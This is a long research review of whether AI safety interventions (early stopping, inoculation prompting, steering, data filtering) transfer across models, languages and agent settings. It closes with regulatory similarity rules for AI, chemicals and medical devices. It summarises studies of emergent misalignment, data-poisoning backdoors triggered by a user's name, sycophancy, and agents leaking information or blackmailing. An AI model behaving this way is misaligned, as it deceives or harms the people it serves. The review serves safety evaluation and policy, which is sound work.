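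Differences in model size and training data explain much of the disagreement. The correlation in the first study comes mainly from models above 200 billion parameters, while the largest model in the second has 70 billion. Schreiber and Goldstein found almost no misalignment in their smallest models after training on insecure code, but all 12 of their models became misaligned after training on reckless medical advice. Insecure code was only one of the 13 datasets in the other study. Someone who tested insecure code only on small models would have wrongly concluded that it was harmless in large ones too.

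### Model family

Models of similar size can react very differently to the same training. Domingues and colleagues measured a shift of 0.565 in the 14-billion-parameter Ministral 3 and 0.220 in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma. Some of that gap may come from reduced competence rather than misalignment, because Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points of capability, and a less competent model gives more answers that look bad. Each figure also comes from a single seed per dataset, and the verdicts on insecure code showed that the choice of seed can matter a lot.

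**Early stopping.** Schreiber and Goldstein found a remedy for emergent misalignment that worked in several model families. They saved copies of each model during training and kept the last one that wasn't significantly more misaligned than a model trained on secure code. Emergent misalignment had appeared in seven combinations of open model and seed. In five of these, the copy they kept had at least 90% of the skill the training was meant to teach, and in the other two it had 75% and 87%.

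Stopping training early carried over to other models, but the last safe step ranged from 8 to 36 out of 40. It also varied between runs of the same model. Qwen3-235B was safe until step 24 with one seed but only until step 12 with the other, so a developer who copied the stopping point from the first run would have stopped too late in the second. The method's success also depended on the training topic. After training on medical advice, no model could avoid the misalignment and keep 90% of the skill, perhaps because the test itself asked about harm and safety.

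**Inoculation prompting** also aims to prevent bad habits from spreading. During training on flawed examples, researchers add a prompt that explicitly asks for the bad behaviour. The model should then link the behaviour to the request and behave well without that request. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found that a prompt generally works better the more strongly it brings out the behaviour before training, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four experiments. This gives developers a way to choose a prompt for a new model, but it didn't help with a base version of Qwen 2, which hadn't been trained to follow instructions, because none of the prompts brought out the behaviour.

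Small changes in a prompt's wording can affect how well it works. Tan and colleagues (2025) report that prompts mentioning "malice" almost completely prevented emergent misalignment from insecure code, while prompts that mentioned only being "evil" were somewhat less effective. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that its prompts often failed to bring out the unwanted behaviour at all. The team generated ten rewordings of one prompt and kept the best, which told the model to play a wicked adviser. Anyone moving to another model should expect to retune the prompt again.

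Inoculation also hides some of the behaviour instead of removing it. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts could bring suppressed behaviour back in two sizes of Qwen2.5, especially if they put the model in an internal state like the one it had during training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested an inoculation prompt that cut misaligned answers from 11% to 2% when the model had no special instructions, but the rate was 13% with some test prompts. A panel that saw only the 2% result would rate the method too highly, even if the result had been repeated in five different models.

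**Poisoned training data.** Poisoning means adding training examples that give a model a hidden behaviour. The same pattern appeared in different model families, but the amount of data it took differed. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a copy of a model to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. Training a fresh copy on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German, had no effect. But when they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, Qwen3-8B answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. In Gemma-3-4B, the rate rose from zero to as much as 98.7%.

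Their explanation is that the poisoned lists always combine the name with the number task, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. The ordinary lists show the task without German, so the model can link German to the name. This happened in both models, but to very different degrees. When trained only on 100,000 poisoned lists, Qwen answered in German at most 4% of the time, while one run of Gemma reached 74%. A company that tested that dataset on Qwen could judge it nearly harmless, then train Gemma on it and create a backdoor.

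An intervention that has an effect in two models does not necessarily work the same way in both, as *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) illustrates. In a Llama model, the vector for the intended task had an effect of 0.82 on a normalised scale, while four comparison vectors of equal size had effects of 0.09 or less. In a Qwen model, the intended vector had an effect of 0.54, but vectors for three comparison directions had effects of 0.61 to 0.67. Steering had an effect in both models, but in Qwen the effect depended much less on which vector the researchers used, so an account of how steering works in Llama would be a poor basis for predictions about Qwen.

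A way to predict success can also carry over between models even when success itself varies. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) measured how far apart the activations for good and bad examples lie, compared with the spread within each group. In all six models tested, from three families, this ratio correlated strongly with how well steering worked (0.69 to 0.82). A company can calculate the ratio before it steers anything, so it is an easy early check of the kind the transfer procedure calls for.

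However, it predicts only choices between fixed answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found that some layers chosen on a forced-choice test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) transferred poorly to free-form answers in two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compared 23 methods on two models and found that no form of activation steering offered a better balance of effect and side effects than a plain written instruction in either model. A panel rating a steering method should therefore compare it with such an instruction.

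### Language

Most safety training is in English, so every multilingual model is in some sense a test of whether that training transfers to other languages. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 7 to 24 billion parameters in 38 languages. They sorted the languages into 19 with plenty of training text (such as Spanish), 14 with less (such as Tamil), and five almost absent from the data used to train models to follow instructions (such as Khmer). The table shows how often each model preferred the sycophantic answer.

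| Model | Plenty of text | Less text | Almost absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

In all six models, sycophancy was highest in the languages that training hardly covered. The gap between the first and last columns ranged from 11 to 36 points, depending on the model. It also appeared on dangerous topics. For Qwen, the gap was 18 points on neutral subjects and 20 on subjects such as illegal activities.

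Some of this may be because the models didn't understand the language. The researchers gave each model two ready-made answers and calculated which one the model gave a higher probability. A model that can't read Khmer has to choose based on some irrelevant feature of the text, and could easily land near 50%, roughly where four of the six ended up. Rates above 70%, which several models reached on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao, are harder to explain this way, although a consistent quirk in the wording of the answers might produce them.

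The study also doesn't compare the models with versions from before their safety training, so it can't show whether the training helped less in Khmer or the models were already doing worse in Khmer before it.

The most useful rows for a panel are those for Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, which did about as well in the middle group of languages as in the first. Shah and colleagues attribute this to training data and tokenizers (the software that cuts text into pieces for the model) designed for Indian languages. They call this causal evidence, but that is too strong because nobody swapped a tokenizer and repeated the test. Language coverage is still a sensible support factor to check. A company with Tamil-speaking users should ask whether the safety training included Tamil rather than rely on an average over 38 languages. Fukui's 16-language study, which tested an added instruction instead of ordinary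 training, is another reason to check each language separately.

### Version

New versions of an AI model often differ greatly from earlier ones with the same name, and a technique's benefit can quickly disappear between versions. This happened with DoLa, a technique for making answers more truthful. It compares a model's predictions at the last layer with those at an earlier one and favours words whose probability has risen, on the theory that factual knowledge builds up gradually from layer to layer. Its inventors reported results only for the first generation of Llama models.

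Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa on ten models. On one measure from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, accuracy rose in two models, stayed the same in five and fell in three. It rose from 26% to 32% in the original Llama 7B, stayed at 29% in Llama 2 7B and 32% in Llama 3 8B, and fell from 44% to 39% in Qwen 2 72B. The researchers had retuned DoLa for every model, so the method itself failed, not just a particular setting. In the models they examined, the probabilities of right and wrong answers jumped at the same layer, which leaves little for DoLa to compare.

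Emergent misalignment seems to have become weaker in newer model versions. Domingues and colleagues measured a shift of 0.079 in Gemma 4 31B, well below the shifts in the two Gemma 3 models, and 0.001 in Qwen3.8 27B. However, Gemma 4's average includes a shift of 0.425 in deception, and Qwen3.8 may have received a weaker intervention. The researchers trained small add-on components called adapters and left the original parameters unchanged. Because Qwen3.8 has a different architecture, the adapters changed the attention mechanism in only 16 of its 64 layers. The setup was designed for other models, so the near-zero shift is weak evidence that Qwen3.8 is immune.

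*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) is the one good test of moving a setting to another model without retuning, though it concerns mathematics, not safety. It took steering vectors that improved one version of a model and put them into related versions: the base model, the one trained to follow instructions, and the one specialised in maths. Most of the swaps gave the recipient a worthwhile part of the gain it got from its own vectors. This suggests that a safety vector might still work after a modest update, which a developer could check in an afternoon.

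Comparing only the first and newest versions can also hide a setback between them. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) tracked the gap between code that works and code that is also secure. For the models of Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot, the gap was narrower in the newest version than in the first, but it widened in between. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) found that newer versions of three coding agents were safer than their predecessors, by different amounts, but its comparison can't show which training change was responsible. A panel should ask for results from at least three versions before it relies on a trend.

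### From chat to agent tasks

An agent is a model inside a **scaffold**, software that lets it plan, use tools or divide work among copies of itself. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on the same safety questions, both directly and through three scaffolds. Its roughly 60,000 scored tests followed a plan registered in advance. Two scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than one percentage point. The third, which splits each question into parts and merges the answers, lowered it by 7.3 points.

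Averaging the results obscures large differences between models. With the third scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points worse on sycophancy and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better on the same questions. A company can't use results like these to predict even whether its own model would improve or get worse.

Much of the change comes from the format of the questions. The scaffold dropped the multiple-choice options when it split up the questions, and Gringras found that including or removing the options moves the score by about 5 to 20 points on most of the tests, even without that scaffold. The tests also use written answers, so the scores are weak evidence of whether an agent will delete the wrong files. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a better design for that purpose, in which a model gets identical prompts and rules twice, once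 as a chatbot and once with tools for transferring money.

*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that refusal training can't carry over from chatbots to agents at all. A chatbot does harm through its words, so a model can learn to recognise it. Whether an agent may send a payment depends on what the user authorised, which may not be in the model's input. The paper recommends limiting the agent's permissions from outside. The argument is good for unauthorised payments but weaker for requests that are harmful whoever makes them, such as writing ransomware.

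Keeping harmful actions out of the training data may not be enough to prevent harmful behaviour in agents either. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), researchers trained agents on records of tool use that other models produced under harmless instructions. The agents leaked information in 15.5% of tests when trained on Gemini's records and 11.0% when trained on Claude's, against a baseline of 4.6%. The rate of blackmail, the other behaviour they measured, stayed close to zero.

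*The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents were more likely to avoid a harmful action if they had first completed a few ordinary tasks. Safety improved in all seven models tested, by 9% in one and 52% in another. This intervention therefore seems to improve safety fairly dependably, but a company that needs a particular level of safety has to measure the gain in its own agent.

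### From research models to production models

Companies most want to know whether results from small, open models hold in the models they sell, but this question has the least evidence. Searches up to December 2026 found no published study that took a safety intervention developed on a research model, applied it unchanged to a commercial product and measured the effect.

The closest case is early stopping. Schreiber and Goldstein confirmed that GPT-4o becomes misaligned after training on insecure code, but they couldn't stop early because OpenAI's training service gave them no access to copies saved along the way. Instead, they trained the model at 3% of the usual learning rate (the size of each adjustment), which removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept 98% of the skill. This result is useful but concerns a different intervention, so only the idea that less training on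 the bad data does less damage carried over.

Inoculation prompting has also had some success in a commercial model, GPT-4.1-mini. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a drop in misaligned answers from about 20% to 3%, but warn that suitable prompts can bring back much of the behaviour.

Tests on small models can also understate a risk. According to Clarke and colleagues, earlier researchers trained GPT-4.1 on outdated bird names, and it began answering many kinds of questions like someone from the 19th century. The effect was much weaker in open models. Clarke and colleagues then kept the outdated names for a user called Michael and added modern names for other users. With this change, two small open models took on the old-fashioned persona in more than 70% of their answers to Michael, so they had been capable of the behavior even though the original training didn't bring it out. A failure to reproduce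 a harm in a research model may therefore mean only that researchers haven't found the training setup that produces it.

Different interventions can also share a name, so findings about one may not apply to another. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists filtering of training data among the safety measures for a released model. That filtering dealt with personal data and sexual content, and the developers leave detection tailored to individual harms for later. It is a sensible precaution, but it differs from the filtering that made models lose medical knowledge. The automated-researchers study left the same gap between its small models and Claude.

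### The results in one table

"Supported" means that the effect had the same direction in all or nearly all the systems tested, even if its size varied or the researchers retuned the method. "Mixed" means that the effect appeared in some systems, languages or prompts but not in others. "Failed" means that it disappeared in most of them. More than half of the cells are untested. The entries for early stopping apply only to training on insecure code, and the entry for steering across versions comes from tests on maths problems. The last two rows describe harmful effects, so "supported" is an unfavourable result there.

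| Intervention or finding | Size | Family | Language | Version | Chat to agent | Research to production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering and function vectors | Mixed | Mixed | Untested | Mixed | Untested | Untested |
| DoLa | Failed | Failed | Untested | Failed | Untested | Untested |
| Inoculation prompting | Mixed | Mixed | Untested | Untested | Untested | Mixed |
| Early stopping | Supported | Supported | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
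| Filtering training data | Supported | Untested | Untested | Untested | Failed | Untested |
| Safety training against sycophancy | Untested | Untested | Mixed | Untested | Mixed | Untested |
| Emergent misalignment | Mixed | Mixed | Untested | Mixed | Untested | Mixed |
| Poisoned training data | Supported | Supported | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |

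## Rules that let evidence about one product count for another

AI companies release new models faster than anyone can repeat a full set of safety tests. Regulators of chemicals and medical devices have faced a similar problem for decades. They let a company rely partly on evidence about an older product if the new one is similar enough. The European Union now has a similar rule for AI models, and experience with the chemical and device rules gives a fair idea of where it could go wrong.

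### The EU rule for similar models

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way to meet them. According to *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission), 21 organisations have signed the whole Code, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter.

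That chapter normally requires a company to assess the risks of a model, bring in outside evaluators and report to the EU's AI Office before release. The company can do less if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a **safe reference model**. *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025) explains the purpose with Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models. If the company releases all three together, shows that Opus is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, it will do most of the work on Opus.

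A new model has to meet three conditions:

1. The company foresees no "materially different systemic risk scenario" for it.
2. Its scores on relevant quick benchmarks are "all lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" the reference model's.
3. There are no known differences that "could be reasonably foreseen to result in a material increase in the systemic risk".

The reference model's developer must have completed a full assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent the AI Office a report, unless the model was on the market before the chapter came out on 10 July 2025. The company must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards, and have no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

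A company decides separately for each risk whether its model qualifies, so a model may qualify for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks. For a risk where the model qualifies, the company doesn't have to use outside evaluators before release or give independent researchers free access afterwards. It can also skip the public summary of its report. If the model qualifies for every risk, the company can skip the six-monthly updates too. It still has to identify the risks, run the benchmarks and justify the comparison to the AI Office.

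METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies, goes a little further and allows lighter testing by the company itself. It still requires the full assessment for any risk where the two models aren't similar.

Dropping the outside evaluators is the most worrying of these savings, because the company itself first judges that its model is similar, and the evaluators are the people most likely to notice if it is wrong.

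### How much the conditions can show

The benchmark condition sounds strict, but it depends almost entirely on the word "negligible". Suppose a new model is exactly as capable as its reference. On each of ten unrelated benchmarks, it has about an even chance of scoring slightly higher by luck. The chance that it scores higher on none of them is:

0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001

A company therefore has to allow some margin, but a wide margin can hide a real increase. If two models each have a true accuracy of 60% on a benchmark of 200 questions, their scores will typically differ by about five points through chance. A company that dismisses any gap below ten points as noise could easily approve a model that is eight points better.

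It would be safer to choose the largest acceptable increase first and then ask enough questions to rule out anything bigger. Ruling out an increase of more than three points takes roughly 3,300 questions per model, if two equally capable models are to have an 80% chance of passing. Samwald and colleagues require a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error, so uncertainty should count against the company, but they don't say how wide the margin should be.

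Another weakness of the condition about known differences is that a company that looks less carefully will know of fewer differences. The official text tells companies to consider a model's architecture, capabilities, tendencies, safeguards and **affordances** (what its surroundings let it do, such as sending email). The copy of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* on the Future of Life Institute's website leaves architecture and affordances out of this condition, so companies should use the official text. Affordances matter because two models with the same parameters can pose very different risks if only one of them can transfer money.

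Small changes can also add up over a long chain of comparisons. The Code lets a company disregard "minor increases in capabilities" that don't materially raise the risk. If each monthly version scores one point higher than the last on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, no single step looks important, but after two years the model is 24 points above the one that had the full assessment. The Code doesn't make clear whether a model that relied on the lighter rules can serve as the reference for the next one. The AI Office could rule this out by requiring every comparison to use a model that had its own full assessment.

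If a reference model turns out to be unsafe, the Code gives the company six months to find another reference for each model that relied on it or complete the work it skipped. In the meantime, the company must still restrict or withdraw any model with unacceptable risks. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. A reference model could lose its status after a serious incident, which would affect every model that relied on it.

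### The rule in 2026

In August 2026, the Commission's page on the Code did not mention a revised text. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission gained the power to enforce the underlying rules on 2 August.

Searches up to December 2026 found no public case of a company using the similarity rule. Companies may still have used it, because they send the justification to the AI Office and don't have to publish a summary for a model that qualifies. This makes it hard for anyone else to learn which comparisons the AI Office accepts.

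Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026) reports that the AI Office met in July with the companies that signed the Code and said that companies may use "marginal risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. These clauses typically let a company relax its safeguards when a competitor's model already poses the same danger. Claiming that two models are similar involves a different comparison, but the office may well be just as demanding about it.

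### Read-across in chemical safety

Chemical companies often predict the toxicity of one substance from tests on a similar one, a method called **read-across**. It saves money and reduces animal testing. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) checks these predictions under the EU's chemicals law, and its *Read-Across Assessment Framework (RAAF)* sets out how assessors do so.

An assessor first sorts the prediction into one of six scenarios, using up to three questions:

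- Does the prediction rely on one tested substance or on a group of them?
- Do the substances turn into the same compound, or are they different compounds with the same effect?
- If there is a group, is the effect about equally strong in all its members, or does the strength vary?

Each scenario has a list of **assessment elements**, the points ECHA considers crucial. For each element, the assessor answers set questions and picks one of several predefined conclusions, which are scored from 5 (acceptable with high confidence) to 1 (not acceptable). A 3 means there is just enough confidence to accept the prediction, and a 2 means the company would need to improve its case.

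When test results for one substance are used to make a prediction about another that turns into the same compound, the assessor checks nine elements. Four apply to every prediction from a single substance: the identity of the tested substance, the link between its structure and the prediction, the quality of the original study, and possible bias in choosing that substance. The other five concern the mechanism, including whether both substances form the shared compound, how much of it reaches the part of the body it affects, and whether either substance does harm before it changes.

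A rating panel for AI safety could borrow this format, because it makes raters answer the same questions and lets the company see exactly where its argument failed. The element on bias would be especially useful, because a developer with ten earlier models can pick the one with the best results to compare with the new model.

Read-across also requires a reason why the two products should behave alike. Richarz, of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, assessed a case study of small alcohols with three to six carbon atoms. An enzyme turns all of them into reactive compounds with similar potency. The case study uses the highest dose of 2-propen-1-ol that caused no observed harm over 90 days to predict the safe dose for the rest. 2-propen-1-ol is the worst case in the group, so if the mechanism is right, any error should overstate the toxicity of the others.

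The same logic applies to the example of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. The largest model is the worst case for a risk that grows with ability, such as help with designing a weapon. It may not be the worst case for other risks, since a small model could be easier to trick into ignoring its safety training. The company should therefore choose the worst case separately for each risk.

Regulators can use read-across to extend a warning as well as to waive a test. According to the Nordic Council of Ministers, read-across supported the EU's decision to list isobutylparaben as a substance of very high concern. Results for the related butylparaben helped fill a gap in the evidence on sperm quality in rats exposed around birth. A mistaken warning deprives companies of a useful preservative, whereas a mistaken waiver can injure people, so it seems reasonable to accept a weaker similarity for a warning. Similarly,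 a jailbreak that works on one model is a good reason to test its successor, even though a failed jailbreak would not be a good reason to skip that test.

### Substantial equivalence in medical devices

When the US Congress tightened the rules on medical devices in 1976, it let products already on sale stay on the market. A company with a new moderate-risk device can avoid the full approval process if the device is **substantially equivalent** to a legally marketed one, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the company must show that the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

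The predicate, the older device used for comparison, may itself have reached the market by comparison with a still older one. This chain can go back to products from before 1976 that no regulator had ever assessed. A company can also name several predicates, so a new device can count as equivalent even if no earlier product combined all its features.

The ASR XL, a hip implant made by the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary DePuy, is the best-known failure. Its large metal ball moved in a metal cup, and the rubbing could shed particles that damaged surrounding tissue. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it without a clinical trial. DePuy recalled the ASR XL and a related implant in 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 of the two worldwide. British data indicated that about one in eight ASR XL hips needed replacing within five years.

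In a 2013 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the implant's ancestry through a chain of 95 devices going back more than five decades. The chain included early metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had largely stopped using long before.

The Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, reviewed the system in 2011 at the FDA's request. It concluded that comparison with a predicate generally can't establish that a device is safe and effective, because nobody had established this for the original predicates. It recommended replacing the process with one that would also make better use of evidence gathered after a device goes on sale. The report didn't conclude that devices on the market were generally unsafe.

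The FDA replied that it didn't think the process should be eliminated, but was open to improving it. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade association, objected to the report's proposal to replace a known system with an untried one. Ralph Hall, a law professor who defended the process, told Congress in 2011 that more than 99.5% of the submissions he studied had not led to the most serious type of recall.

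Hall's figure is good evidence that most cleared devices don't fail badly. It is less reassuring about the implants that worried the critics, because the total includes many simple products and counts each submission once, however many patients received the device. The FDA later required full approval applications for metal-on-metal hips, in 2016, and proposed in 2023 that companies avoid predicates with design-related recalls.

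The Code has a similar starting point to the device rules, because models on sale before 10 July 2025 can serve as references without a full assessment. A new model can't score noticeably higher than its reference, so the exemption mainly helps models that are weak by today's standards, which limits the danger. The main exception would be a new model that reached a higher level through a long series of "minor" increases.

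| Question | EU Code for AI models | Read-across | US device clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What evidence is there on the older product? | A full assessment, unless it was on sale before 10 July 2025 | An adequate study of the tested substance | An earlier clearance or approval, or sale before the 1976 law |
| Must the company explain why the result should carry over? | Only by showing that the conditions hold | Yes, with a mechanism or a common effect | Only by comparing use and technology |
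| What new data does it need? | Quick benchmarks | Whatever the mechanism leaves uncertain | Often laboratory tests, seldom a clinical trial |
| What limits a long chain? | The cap on benchmark scores | Each prediction starts from a real study | Very little |
| What if the older product proves unsafe? | Six months to find another reference or finish the assessment | The prediction loses its basis | Later devices can usually stay on sale |

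Read-across is the better of the two older systems as a model for AI safety, because it judges similarity with respect to a particular harm. But it requires a known mechanism, and researchers seldom know the mechanism behind a training method.

### Bridging data

**Bridging data** are a small set of new results that connect existing evidence to a new case. For example, under a 1998 international guideline, a company that has tested a drug in Europe may need only a modest extra study in Japan. That study might check whether the same dose has the same effect in Japanese patients, and the company can then rely on its larger European trials for the other evidence it needs.

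The approval rule for generic drugs shows how to set the pass mark. The maker typically gives a few dozen volunteers both the original and the copy, and measures how much of the drug reaches the blood. The 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two amounts has to lie between 80% and 125%. An imprecise study has a wide interval and fails, so the maker can't pass by testing too few people to find a difference.

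A company comparing AI models could do the same. Suppose it decides in advance that a new model's rate of answering harmful requests may exceed the reference model's by at most one percentage point. It sends 2,000 harmful requests to each model. The reference model answers 2% of them and the new model answers 2.5%. The difference is half a point, but the upper end of its 90% interval is about 1.3 points, so the new model fails. If the company had planned for 5,000 requests per model and found the same rates, the upper end would have been just under one point and the new model would have passed.

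Blood levels are a useful shortcut for generic drugs because researchers know that an ingredient should have the same effect if it reaches the blood in the same amount and at the same speed. AI safety has few shortcuts that are as well understood, so a panel should ask for evidence that a quick test predicts the harm in question.

### A fine-tuned model

Suppose a company fully assesses a chat model, then fine-tunes it to answer patients' questions for a hospital. The fine-tuned model scores the same on tests of weapons knowledge, so it meets the Code's benchmark condition, but those scores don't show that its safeguards still work. Schreiber and Goldstein's 12 models all became misaligned after training on reckless medical advice, and a few bad examples in the hospital's data might cause some misalignment too.

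Under read-across, the company would explain why each safeguard should still work. A filter that runs as a separate program hasn't changed, so the company mainly needs to check that it can handle medical language. Refusal training is a harder case because its effects are stored in the parameters that the fine-tuning altered. The company therefore needs bridging data from both the original and the new model, such as results from the test with 5,000 requests and from a set of longer audited conversations.

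If the hospital asks for another version six months later, the company should compare it with the original chat model as well as with the first hospital version. This is easy because the company can store the original model and its test results, whereas device makers often have no easy way to compare a new device with one from 1975.

A start-up that fine-tunes someone else's downloadable model has the parameters, but under the Code it should also have all the other information it would need for a full assessment. Few developers publish that much about their training, so the start-up would probably have to do the full assessment or get the information from the developer.

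### A new model generation

A new flagship model will usually fail the benchmark condition, because companies build new generations to score higher. It should fail, because the safest prediction in read-across starts from the most harmful member of a group, and for a danger that grows with ability, that member is the new model itself. Earlier models can show a trend, but a new ability might break it.

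Older evidence can still reduce the work by helping the company decide which attacks to try first and which safeguards to keep. If a filter worked on three earlier generations, a bridging test could show whether it still catches known attacks, though a more capable model may help attackers invent new attacks. For training methods, where the support factors are mostly unknown, the company should plan to measure the effect again.

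Once the flagship has its own full assessment, it can serve as the reference for smaller models of the same generation. Last year's flagship may be unsuitable as a reference, since a new small model can outscore it. The company should still test each small model's refusals directly, because lower benchmark scores are not evidence that its safety training worked as well as the flagship's.

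## Turning a rating into advice and revising it

A panel needs more than a certainty rating to advise whether to use a safeguard. If good trials establish with high certainty that a filter blocks 3% of attacks but also a third of ordinary questions, few companies should want it. The panel therefore has to judge the **strength of recommendation** separately, which is how sure it is that following the advice would do more good than harm.

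### Strong and conditional advice

GRADE panels make either strong or conditional recommendations. According to *European society for organ transplantation clinical practice guideline on prevention and treatment*, nearly all informed patients would follow a strong recommendation, and a government can adopt it as policy in most situations. Most patients would follow a conditional one, but a substantial number wouldn't, so doctors should discuss it with each patient. In AI safety, a regulator could turn a strong recommendation into a requirement and let each company decide whether a conditional one fits its circumstances.

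*GRADE guidelines 15 going from evidence to recommendation* (2013) lists four things to weigh: the likely benefits and harms, the certainty of those estimates, the values of the people affected, and the resources needed. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) adds feasibility, acceptability and equity, which matter most when a panel advises a whole population. It also asks panels to state the values behind their advice.

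When certainty is low, advice should normally be conditional. GRADE's developers make exceptions for five situations, which MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence* describes as cases where a panel would have little regret if later evidence proved it wrong.

| Situation | Strong advice | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| A threat to life, a possible benefit and little harm | For the intervention | Suspending an agent that seems to be altering a hospital's drug orders |
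| Uncertain benefit, certain harm | Against it | A filter that might stop a few scams but blocks most questions about cancer |
| Options that may work equally well, one clearly cheaper or safer | For the cheaper or safer one | Two monitors with similar results in small tests, one at a tenth of the price |
| Options that certainly work equally well, one possibly riskier or costlier | Against the possibly riskier or costlier one | Two proven training methods, one of which may teach models to hide their reasoning |
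| Possible catastrophic harm | Against the intervention | Letting a model run a power grid after a few tests hinted at sabotage |

*Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* counts 57 recommendations in Irish national guidelines that used one of these exceptions, 36 of them because of a threat to life. AI safety panels will probably use that exception often too, because almost any safeguard might prevent a catastrophe through some chain of events. A panel should therefore check that the safeguard does little harm. A possible catastrophe is a good reason not to release a model, but it isn't evidence that a particular safeguard works.

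### A cheap safeguard and a costly one

Suppose a company sells a chat model that knows a lot of biology. Analysts put the chance that someone uses it in an attack next year at 1 in 1,000, and the damage at $100 billion. The expected loss is then $100 million.

The company is considering two safeguards. The first is a review queue, in which a second model flags dangerous-looking requests and a trained person reads each answer before it goes out. The second is a replacement model trained from scratch on data without the dangerous biology. For each safeguard, the panel has low certainty that it would cut the risk by at least 10%. Its best guess for each is a 20% cut, with a plausible range from zero to 40%.

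| Criterion | Review queue | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | $20 million expected, from zero to $40 million | The same |
| Harm | Some scientists wait up to a day for an answer | The model may lose biology that doctors need |
| Cost | $200,000 a year | $30 million and a four-month delay |
| Values | Nearly everyone would accept the wait | People disagree about how much useful knowledge to give up |
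| Feasibility | Needs a few trained reviewers | Needs a large amount of computing power |
| If it doesn't work | The company switches it off within an hour | The money and time are gone |
| Advice | Strongly for | Conditionally against, pending better evidence |

The queue pays for itself if it cuts the risk of an attack by 0.2%, while retraining has to cut it by 30%. The advice on the queue also depends less on the analysts' guess about how likely an attack is. If the true chance is 1 in 10,000, the queue needs to cut the risk by only 2%, but retraining would cost more than it saves even if it eliminated the risk.

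For retraining, the panel can work out how much a better study would be worth. Suppose cuts of zero, 20% and 40% are equally likely. Retraining would then lose $30 million, lose $10 million or gain $10 million. It would lose $10 million on average, so it isn't worth doing on current evidence. A study that revealed the true figure in advance would have a one in three chance of leading to the $10 million gain, so it would be worth up to $3.3 million. A real study would be worth less because it would leave some doubt, but a trial on small models might cost far less than $3.3 million.

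These figures count everyone's losses. If the company would bear only 1% of the damage from an attack, its own expected benefit from the queue is $200,000, which just covers the cost. A regulator could strongly favour the queue while the company sees no reason to adopt it, so the panel should state whose costs and benefits it has counted.

### How much evidence to demand

Many AI safety measures will have low ratings for years, so it matters how much evidence lawmakers want before they act. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks.

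One reason is that the existing evidence isn't a fair sample of the dangers. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers tend to study harms that are easy to measure. A disaster that hasn't happened leaves no record. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the one that destroyed it, and by the formula for unbroken runs of success, nine out of nine is compatible with a failure rate of 28%. Lawyers also warn companies against writing dangers down because the documents could lose them a court case, and waiting for evidence doesn't help much if nobody has a reason to produce it.

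Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. **Substantive regulation** limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning some uses of a model. **Process regulation** sets requirements for how developers work, such as registering large models, commissioning outside risk assessments and reporting incidents. They accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules now, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 goals for such rules.

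Casper and colleagues direct part of their criticism at a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 co-authors, which wanted risks to meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt highly committal policies. They point out that five of the 17 authors had industry ties that the article didn't disclose.

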